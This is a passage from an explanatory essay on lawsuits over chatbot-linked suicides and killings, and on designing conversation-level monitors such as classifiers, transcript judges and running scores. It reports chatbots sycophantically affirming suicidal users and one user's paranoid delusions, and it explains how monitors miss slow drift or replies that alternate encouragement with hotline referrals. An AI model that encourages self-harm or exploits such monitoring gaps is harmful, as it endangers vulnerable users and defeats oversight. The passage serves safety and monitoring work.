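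OpenAI also disputes that Adam was isolated. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. If he had, and they didn't respond, the chatbot may have stood in for support that he lacked for other reasons.

Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports the company's remaining argument, which is that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his suicide. In product liability, misuse normally defeats a claim only if the company couldn't have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide, so it clearly expected users to have such conversations. Misuse might still reduce the damages, since a civil court doesn't face the all-or-nothing choice that Binder and Chiesa criticised in Carter's case.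 That would mean assigning a percentage of the blame to a dead child, which many people would find distasteful.

OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raine family's original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI is thus asking the court to judge the conversation as a whole, while the family accuses OpenAI of failing to do so when Adam was alive. No court has yet decided what the transcripts show.

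### Does a company know what its software has flagged?

The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores content for signs of harm, scored Adam's conversations throughout and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By then ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, scored 0%.

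The family also says that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. These figures are weaker evidence, because a reply that offers a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide. OpenAI's hundred referrals must therefore account for some of ChatGPT's total.

Anyone who says that OpenAI *knew* Adam was in danger has to explain how a company can know something that perhaps nobody in it had noticed. The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), from a federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a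 colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies split up knowledge among their staff and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance as a result.

This is called the collective-knowledge doctrine. The facts fit cumulative encouragement well, because each cheque was below the limit but anyone who added them up could see that the total was above it.

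Critics object that combining innocent pieces of knowledge can produce a guilty mind that nobody had. The objection resembles Parfit's remark that if each of us is blameless, we can't deserve blame together. In a 1997 law review article, *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*, Hagemann and Grinstein argued that courts had hardly ever relied on the collective knowledge doctrine alone, and that the bank's conviction rested on evidence that it deliberately avoided learning the truth. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

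Even the court in Boston didn't add up employees' intentions. To convict, the jury also had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, which jurors could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

Applying the doctrine to Adam's chats would stretch it further. The bank's tellers had seen the cheques, whereas a score in a database may never have reached a person. A court would also have to establish that the scores existed while Adam was alive. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could run old messages through it after a death. Those later scores would show what the company could have found out, but not what it knew.

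If the flags existed at the time, they probably still wouldn't prove that OpenAI knew about Adam in the sense the criminal law requires. They would be strong evidence of negligence, which depends only on what a careful company would have noticed. They could also support a finding of wilful blindness if managers had realised that the software was identifying people in danger and had arranged not to look. The family says OpenAI could analyse whole conversations and already cut off requests for copyrighted text automatically. OpenAI might answer that it had good reasons not to have staff read private chats, but that wouldn't explain why software couldn't have acted on the flags.

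Knowledge of a general danger is easier to prove and may be more important. OpenAI didn't have to know anything about Adam to know that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. It said in August 2025 that it had learned this over time, but gave no date. If executives knew before April and left the product as it was, that would look like recklessness towards users in general. It could also expose the company to punitive damages, which in California require proof that an officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded people's safety or was guilty of similar misconduct.

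### Are a chatbot's words speech?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that moments before his death he told it he would "come home right now". Read alone, the message would seem to mean that he was on his way home.

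The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to Brittain's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, Conway wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She ruled only that the companies hadn't shown at that stage that such words are protected, and left open whether they can be.

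There is a reasonable case that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, because it also covers people's right to receive information, and readers may value a text regardless of who or what produced it. But the companies' position is awkward. A company will say that nobody intended what the chatbot wrote to avoid liability for incitement or for encouraging suicide, yet it may have to say that the words expressed something on somebody's behalf to claim free speech.

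Older cases about media and suicide are of limited help to these companies. In 1988 a California appeal court rejected a claim against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company by the parents of a 19-year-old who had listened to Osbourne's songs shortly before his suicide. Osbourne had addressed the songs to the public and knew nothing of the young man, whereas a chatbot's replies are written for one user and take account of what that user has just said.

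Conway also let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a ruling of this kind as concerning how a chatbot works, including its default settings, reinforcement loops and lack of safeguards. The distinction suits cumulative encouragement in some ways, since a chatbot's tendency to agree comes from training and shows up across many replies. But users encounter that design only through words, so it is hard to separate the design from the ideas.

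The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who killed himself in April 2026, will test this question. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into dark conversations about philosophy. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Few people would want a court to decide which ancient philosophers a teenager may discuss, so the family's lawyers blame a design that they say used such ideas to keep him talking. They also say that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. The second complaint is much stronger because it doesn't depend on objecting to the philosophy itself.

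Garcia's suit also tested whether anyone besides the company that runs a chatbot can be at fault. According to Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that represented her, Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help while knowing of the dangers. Conway also kept both of Character.AI's founders in the case because of their personal involvement, the nonprofit says. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. No jury heard the case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling, so it remains one trial judge's early view.

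### Two lawsuits about one set of conversations

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a California state court over the killing. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court, partly over his suicide.

Both estates say that months of conversation with ChatGPT deepened Soelberg's paranoia. He had posted videos of many of the chats. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* that the chatbot told him he wasn't mentally ill and agreed that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. The published chats contain no specific discussion of him killing himself or his mother, although his estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill her. Her estate says OpenAI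 has refused to hand over the full chat history.

If the missing chats don't mention killing either, the two estates will have to argue that a chatbot can encourage violence without referring to it. That is plausible, because a man convinced that his mother is trying to murder him may become violent without anyone suggesting it. But the law on solicitation and aiding crimes concerns support for a particular act, so the estates are better off arguing that the product was defective.

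OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the son's case or pause it while the state case went ahead. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, so both cases may proceed, but he made no finding about what ChatGPT had done. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he considered whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death a separate question from whether it caused Soelberg's. The duty to warn depends on which risks a company knew about or should have known about, and the risk of violence to others "may not be the same risk" as suicide.

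OpenAI's public statements suggest that it had some notice of the dangers to both users and third parties. Three months before the deaths, it had admitted that the GPT-4o update it withdrew had fuelled users' anger, which is a danger to both groups.

Adams's estate has the more sympathetic case. Adams never used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't say that she misused it or ignored a warning, and the decision that led to her death wasn't hers. Her son's estate has to ask for compensation on behalf of the man who killed her. But companies usually owe more to their customers than to strangers, and OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to protect someone it had never dealt with.

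OpenAI has made that sort of argument about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man killed in the attack alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, saying that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

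"Could not have known" might mean that the gunman's messages didn't reveal his plan. That would be a good defence, just as it would be for the running coach whose runner had an undetectable heart condition. The phrase might instead mean that the messages revealed the plan but nobody at OpenAI read them. That defence works only if the company had no duty to look.

### State governments step in

Prosecutors would find it hard to charge a chatbot company with encouraging a death, because they normally have to prove that someone at the company had a guilty mind. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is considering it anyway. He widened an earlier investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges, then sued the company on June 1, 2026 (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). In September he said he would push for new criminal penalties for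 companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). His proposal may mean that he doubts current law is enough.

Private lawyers also use criminal law. They can't prosecute anyone, but evidence that a defendant broke a criminal law can help prove fault in a civil case. Tech Justice Law (2026) says the suits it filed in October for Habib's family and two other users allege manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. Proving that the encouragement was deliberate will raise the same difficulty as proving intention does under the English offences.

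Newer state laws differ on whether intention matters. National Law Review's *The Dark Side of AI* (2025) describes a Texas law against developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. A company that trained its model to please people, and ended up with one that agreed with suicidal users, wouldn't have had that intention. New York instead requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. A company can break that rule before anyone is hurt, and nobody has to prove what it intended or what a conversation caused.

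Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same wording. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they weren't. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

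A state suing for deception can show that a company misled its customers without proving why any particular person died, which is the hardest question in the private suits. A win for the states would therefore do little to settle whether encouraging someone over many months is a wrong in itself.

### The California cases in December 2026

Most of the private suits are now together in San Francisco. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases from around California (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and Adams's estate, whose cases were among the 12, had opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers for the families expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San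 Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on December 1, with Judge Ethan Schulman in charge.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot's replies caused a user's death. Schulman may be able to decide for all the families at once whether ChatGPT is a product, and what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o will be much the same in many of the cases. But causation will differ from case to case, so each family will have to prove how a long conversation affected that particular user. OpenAI says Adam Raine had thought about suicide for years, while lawyers for Mathias Habib's family say he had no history of mental illness.

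## How can a monitor judge a whole conversation?

OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's chats, each one separately, so someone would have had to review the flags together to notice a pattern. Conversation-level monitoring combines this evidence automatically. The monitoring software runs alongside the chatbot and scores the conversation, so it can raise an alarm even after the chatbot has drifted. Unlike activation capping, it doesn't change the model's internal workings.

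Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe the problem with two scores for each turn. The score *g* rates the turn by itself, and *G* rates it in light of every turn before it. Risk has accumulated in a harmful conversation if

max *g* < τ and max *G* ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the limits at which each score triggers an alarm. No turn is bad enough to trigger one by itself, but at least one turn is bad enough once the earlier conversation counts. The hard part is calculating *G*, and the main designs differ in how much of the conversation the monitor receives and what it keeps.

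### A classifier on each reply

The simplest monitor scores each reply separately, without attempting *G*. It uses a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to give each reply a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (plainly harmful). If the score reaches a limit, say 0.7, the software blocks the reply or raises an alarm. This takes little computing power and is fast enough to stop a reply before the user reads it. It works well when a reply openly tells someone to die.

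Suppose a classifier scores the chatbot's eight replies to Nora, the invented user from the first section, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. None reaches the limit of 0.7. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would catch turn 4, but also many harmless replies telling people they don't owe their relatives an explanation.

In *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), Park, Afroogh and colleagues tested existing classifiers on dialogues in which the harm mostly depended on context. They measured how often a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful dialogue a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The result was 0.59 for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and 0.51 and 0.34 for two classifiers built to detect abusive language.

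The researchers' own method tracks how likely the chatbot is to use certain emotional words as it writes. It reached 0.67, which is still poor. They acknowledge that it may give a high risk score to a reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", because it can't distinguish sympathy from encouragement when both use gloomy words.

### A sliding window

A sliding window gives the classifier the last few turns instead of only the latest reply. When a new turn arrives, the oldest one drops out.

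With a window of three turns, the monitor would judge turn 8 of Nora's conversation using only turns 6 to 8. In those turns she asks if she is being selfish, doesn't want to visit a friend, and says that she has more or less decided. She doesn't mention ending anything, so the chatbot could again be supporting her decision to leave a job.

A longer window still leaves out whatever came before it. In the replay test by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when hundreds of earlier messages came first, and a 20-message window would leave all of those out. Slow change is also hard to detect with a window. If a chatbot becomes slightly more approving each week, any 20 messages will look much like the 20 before them.

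One remedy is to pin crisis disclosures so that the software keeps them in the window however old they are. With turn 3 pinned, even a three-turn window would contain enough to understand turn 8. This only works if the software recognises the disclosure when it happens, and Nora's was vague.

### A model that reads the full transcript

The software can instead give a language model the whole conversation and ask it, for example, whether the replies favoured suicide. This model, usually called a judge, would read turns 3 and 8 together. It could also use a later reply to reinterpret an early one, such as the chatbot's remark at turn 2 that Nora's sister didn't seem to be hearing her.

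Mishra and colleagues tested three models that read full transcripts. All three separated harmful from safe conversations almost perfectly when the conversations were written by software. On 972 conversations from human sources, one of them, a small version of Llama Guard 3, fell to 0.695 on the same scale, which runs from guessing to perfect, while another, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.997. The researchers' own monitor, which tracks a few signals from turn to turn, scored 0.919.

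Those last results may overstate how well the monitors work. The harmful conversations came from a collection written by people trying to make a model misbehave, and the safe ones came from a collection of ordinary chats. A monitor could do well by telling the collections apart. The tests also mostly involved users seeking forbidden information, which is easier to define than encouragement.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested a judge on conversations closer to Nora's. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with problems such as depression or mania. The judge scored each turn and then the whole conversation for concerning behaviour.

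They also collected 488 ratings of single turns from 27 clinicians. The judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Ratings of the same turn by two clinicians correlated at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, though the clinicians' agreement with each other was low.

Whole conversations may be easier to judge. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study rated 270 of them, and his agreement with the judge was 0.73 on a related measure. One author's ratings are weaker evidence than those of 27 clinicians, but higher agreement on whole conversations makes sense, because someone rating a single turn has to guess where the conversation is heading.

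A judge that runs only at the end of a conversation can't give a warning during it. Running it after every turn takes a lot of computation, because it has to reread the whole conversation each time. Over 200 turns, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 turns, compared with 200 for a classifier that scores each reply once. Software can reuse some of the earlier computation, but models still recall details less well as a transcript grows. And if a user opens a new chat every night, no single transcript contains the full history.

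### A running score

A running score is a single number that the monitor updates after every turn. Statisticians developed the method, known as a cumulative sum, in the 1950s to detect when a factory process had gone slightly but persistently wrong. The rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the score for the reply at turn t, S_(t−1) is the running score after the previous turn, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts each turn. The running score starts at zero. It rises when a reply scores above k and falls when a reply scores below k, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the running score reaches a limit, h.

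With k = 0.3 and h = 1.0, Nora's conversation produces these figures:

| Turn | What the chatbot does | Score for the reply (x) | Running score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sympathises with her exhaustion | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Suggests that her sister isn't hearing her | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Thanks her for her honesty but doesn't ask if she is safe | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Tells her that she owes her sister no explanation | 0.5 | 0.3 |
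| 5 | Says it makes sense for a way out to feel like relief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Assures her that she has thought carefully | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | Supports her in avoiding a friend | 0.6 | 1.1 (alarm) |
| 8 | Trusts her to know what is right | 0.6 | 1.4 |

At turn 7 the running score is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1. The alarm comes one turn before Nora says she has more or less decided, although no reply has reached the single-message limit of 0.7.

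Stopping the score at zero keeps harmless replies from offsetting later harmful ones. If the score could go negative, 50 harmless replies about homework, each scoring 0.1, would lower it to −10. The chatbot could then give 36 replies as bad as Nora's worst without setting off an alarm.

### Choosing k and h

The allowance k determines how bad a reply has to be before it counts against the chatbot, and h determines how much has to build up before the alarm. Raising either reduces false alarms but delays warnings. In Nora's case, lowering k to 0.2 would bring the alarm forward to turn 6, while raising it to 0.4 would mean no alarm in any of the eight turns. With k back at 0.3, an h of 0.5 would trigger the alarm at turn 5, and an h of 2.0 would delay it until turn 10 if the replies kept scoring 0.6.

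In long conversations, k and h aren't interchangeable. If an affectionate but harmless companion's replies score 0.35 each and k is 0.3, every reply adds 0.05 and the alarm goes off at turn 20. Doubling h only delays the alarm until turn 40, while raising k above 0.35 prevents it. A sensible value for k therefore lies between the typical score in safe conversations and the typical score in harmful ones. If those scores are close together, no setting will work well.

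Without k, the score would grow with length, and every long conversation would eventually look dangerous. Tests can miss this mistake. Mishra and colleagues point out that in one collection, every gradual attempt to get harmful help has three user turns, while every conversation in the comparison group has only one. A monitor could get a perfect result there just by counting turns.

Some evidence suggests that an early alarm is worth a few extra mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning than in a matched version without the change. The difference was still detectable five turns later, but it was small, at an estimated 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

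### What a running score misses

The model that scores each reply needs the earlier conversation, or at least a good summary of it. If a classifier rates Nora's turn 8 without turn 3 in its input, it may give the turn 0.1 instead of 0.6, and adding such numbers into a running score won't correct the error.

If the scores for each turn are accurate, averaging them recovers much of what a full reading would find. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the judge's score for the whole conversation, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Closely related Claude models produced both sets of scores, so both may miss the same problems.

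The running score can also miss a chatbot that alternates between encouragement and referrals. If the chatbot repeatedly scores 0.6 for encouraging a user and then 0 for giving a crisis number, the running score moves between 0.3 and 0 and stays far below the alarm threshold. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Under this rule, each referral might have cancelled the score for whatever the chatbot had said just before it.

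A milder version of the problem occurs when a conversation recovers. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four patterns in their conversations: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that stayed high, and a rise followed by a fall. After a rise and fall, the running score may be back at zero, leaving no record of the rise. A monitor can deal with this by also storing the highest score reached.

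### Carrying the score into the next conversation

Suppose Nora closes the app after turn 6, when her running score is 0.8, and opens a new chat the next day. If the running score restarts at zero, two more replies that each score 0.6 raise it only to 0.6. If the monitor carries over half of the old score, she starts at 0.4, and the same two replies raise it to 0.7 and then 1.0, which triggers the alarm.

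It is hard to decide how much information a monitor should carry over from one chat to the next. Carrying over everything would mean treating someone as a risk months after a bad week, but carrying over nothing would let the chatbot start afresh every night while the user is still affected by earlier chats. Whatever scores the replies also has to understand the new chat, so the monitor needs a record of what happened as well as a risk score.

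OpenAI has built something like that record. THE Journal (2025) reported that the company was developing safeguards that would remain effective over long conversations and across several chats. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separates them from the memory that personalises ChatGPT. That separation is sensible because warnings should not be stored in a profile that makes the chatbot more agreeable.

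Across more than 4,000 evaluations, raters gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters more here than it might in an ordinary summary, because a note that wrongly records that someone was researching a novel gives that person an excuse in the next conversation.

### The user's danger and the chatbot's contribution

If a monitor gives each conversation a single score, a high score could mean that the user is in danger or that the chatbot is making things worse. It should measure these separately because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a man describes a plan to kill himself, and the chatbot asks if he is safe, takes his answer seriously and persuades him to call his brother. He is in grave danger, but the replies are good. A company that used a single score would count this among its worst conversations,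 and might train its model to avoid others like it.

The opposite problem occurs in turn 8, when Nora says she feels at peace. A monitor that tracked her distress might record an improvement just as the chatbot endorses her decision.

Some safeguards assess only the user's side of a conversation. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that scans live conversations on claude.ai, its consumer site, for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. When it finds them, the site shows a banner with ways to reach human help. Even if the classifier worked perfectly, it would not show whether Claude's replies were good.

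The two scores should also fall at different rates. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, so the score for the user's danger has to be able to fall quickly. The score for the chatbot's contribution should fall more slowly, because the user feeling better doesn't change what the chatbot already said.

A monitor can't assess a chatbot's replies completely independently of the user, because the effect of a reply depends on who receives it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania were more concerning than their replies to users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that conversations with healthy users were safer than those with vulnerable ones. The monitor should therefore use what it knows about the user to interpret a reply, but it shouldn't count the user's level of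 risk by itself against the chatbot.

### From blame to signals

The five features of blameworthy conversations from the discussion of responsibility can each become something that a monitor records about the chatbot's replies.

| Feature | What the monitor records | What might make it innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge of the danger | Each crisis disclosure, and what the chatbot says after it | The user was clearly describing a story or a distant past |
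| A steady direction | Whether each reply favours the act, opposes it or does neither | The replies favour something harmless, such as taking time off |
| Displacing other advisers | Replies that discourage contact with a person or service, and whether they suggest anyone else | That person has hurt the user |
| Pressure against second thoughts | What the chatbot says after the user expresses doubt | The doubt is about getting help, and the chatbot argues for getting it |
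| Missed chances to reverse course | Turns since a disclosure without a question about safety or an offer of help | The user has already given a believable answer |

Nora's conversation would set off all of them. The count of missed chances starts with her disclosure at turn 3 and rises until turn 8. The monitor would record displacement at turns 4 and 7, and pressure at turn 6, when she asks whether she is being selfish. Every reply from turn 4 on makes it easier for her to go through with it.

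Keeping a separate running score for each signal also solves the problem of a chatbot that alternates between encouragement and crisis hotline numbers. Giving a hotline number would reset the count of missed chances but leave the displacement score unchanged.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. These replies also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. A single score might pass such a reply because most of it is good, whereas separate signals would pick up both the referral and the remark that made the user less likely to follow it.

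A monitor can combine several signals into one decision, but simply averaging them may not work well. Mishra and colleagues track how far a conversation has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A weighted average of the three scored only about 0.60 on their scale, not much better than guessing, so they trained a small model to combine them. A trained model may be more accurate, but a reviewer or court would find it harder to learn why it raised an alarm.

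### When the user has second thoughts

A monitor could easily miss a moment like Michelle Carter's order to get back in the truck if the rest of a long conversation was mild.

In a hypothetical conversation of 20 turns, 19 of the chatbot's replies score 0.1. The other reply comes at turn 12, when the user says he keeps thinking about his children and the chatbot gently reminds him how peaceful he felt about his decision. That reply scores 0.6. The conversation's average is 0.125, which looks very safe. The running score is only slightly more useful, rising to 0.3 at turn 12 and falling back to zero two turns later.

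The designer could set the monitor to add an extra 0.8 whenever a reply discourages second thoughts about the harmful act. The gentle reminder would then raise the running score from zero to 1.1 and trigger an alarm immediately. In Nora's conversation, the alarm would come at turn 6 instead of turn 7.

A push from the chatbot deserves special weight when the user is having second thoughts, because it is more likely to change what happens. But the monitor still needs the signals that build up over the conversation. If a chatbot answers every doubt before the user has it, the monitor will find no second thoughts. The monitor also has to recognise doubts that the user only hints at, and it will sometimes get this wrong. A user who writes "my sister is coming on Sunday" may be looking for a reason to wait, or may just be mentioning the visit.

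### What the companies' tests show

Companies publish more about how their models behave in long conversations than about how well their monitors work. For example, Anthropic's system card compares how its models handle suicide and self-harm. In the single-turn test, a model receives one message that may indicate risk. In the multi-turn test, another Claude model plays the user, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

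| Model | Single turn | Many turns | Many turns on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |

The first two columns show each model without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation). The last column includes the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own site. None of the tests included the extra safeguards, such as monitors, that Anthropic runs in its products.

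Longer conversations have more replies that can fail, which explains at most part of the gap. If each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being acceptable, about 87% of 20-turn conversations would pass. The remaining difference could come from drift, harder scenarios or stricter marking. The margins of error for the multi-turn results without a system prompt are 9 to 14 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

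The instructions on claude.ai help a great deal, but other companies that build products on the same models have to write their own, so their users can't count on the same benefit. Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the company lists holding to a judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

Results from different dates are hard to compare because Anthropic updates its tests. In December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Fable 5.1's 60% doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model is worse. But Anthropic did acknowledge in June 2026 that there were some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the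 instructions on claude.ai had largely dealt with them. A company may therefore need to reset its monitor's k and h with each new model.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could improve conversations that had already gone wrong. It had newer models continue real conversations that users had shared, in which an older Claude model had sometimes responded badly to a person in distress. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

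In a similar test of sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course only 10% of the time. Anthropic hadn't chosen those conversations for having bad replies, so some may not have needed correcting. Even so, a model that handles an obvious crisis well may fail to notice that it has been agreeing too much. A separate monitor would be most useful for catching that kind of failure.

OpenAI's results for its 2026 safety updates also concern replies. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the improvements with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also doesn't give the share of dangerous conversations that the system detects or how often it flags a safe one.

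### Why most alarms could be wrong

False alarms matter so much because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, but few detectors would do much better on such a difficult task. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
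|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The monitor flags only a small share of safe conversations, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct ones by 11 to 1.

Catching more of the dangerous conversations would hardly change this. Even if the monitor caught all 100, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe conversations instead of 1%, about 47% of its alarms would be correct.

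Checking a conversation repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at every turn, and the turns were independent, a harmless conversation of 50 turns would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. A company should therefore measure false alarms over whole conversations of realistic length.

A company could also run the monitor only on conversations that contain a crisis disclosure, where danger is more common. If one in 100 of those conversations were dangerous, about 48% of the alarms would be right. But this approach would miss people like Nora if the software didn't recognise what she meant by "ending it".

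A monitoring system could also keep a running score, which takes little compute, and have a model read the full transcript only after an alarm. Suppose the model confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. It would confirm alarms for 81 dangerous conversations and about 50 safe ones, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be right, but the two stages together would miss 19 dangerous conversations instead of 10. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the second monitor may well misjudge the same conversations as the first.

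How to judge whether an alarm is correct depends on which score triggered it. A reviewer can check the transcript if the monitor reports that the chatbot has discouraged a user from talking to her sister and has never asked if she is safe. But nobody can check a prediction that a user will attempt suicide when the monitor makes it, and the prediction will usually be wrong even for people at high risk.

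## What should happen when a dangerous pattern is found?

Since most alarms may be false, a company needs responses that do little harm to someone who was never in danger. The mildest change only the chatbot's replies. Stronger ones involve other people, such as an employee who reads the chat, a relative or the police. These intrude more on the user's privacy and are harder to undo.

### Responses inside the conversation

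When a monitor detects that the replies are drifting, the software can hand the conversation to a more cautious model or instruct the chatbot to ask whether the user is safe. A user flagged by mistake loses very little from either step. In the experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues, one safer reply slightly improved the replies that followed.

More cautious replies can also drive people away. OpenAI says this happened with Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says she received a string of safer replies in autumn 2025, wrote that she disliked the updates and would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If this account is right, the safer replies may have kept ChatGPT from making things worse, but they didn't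 stop her, and they left OpenAI able to see much less of what she was thinking.
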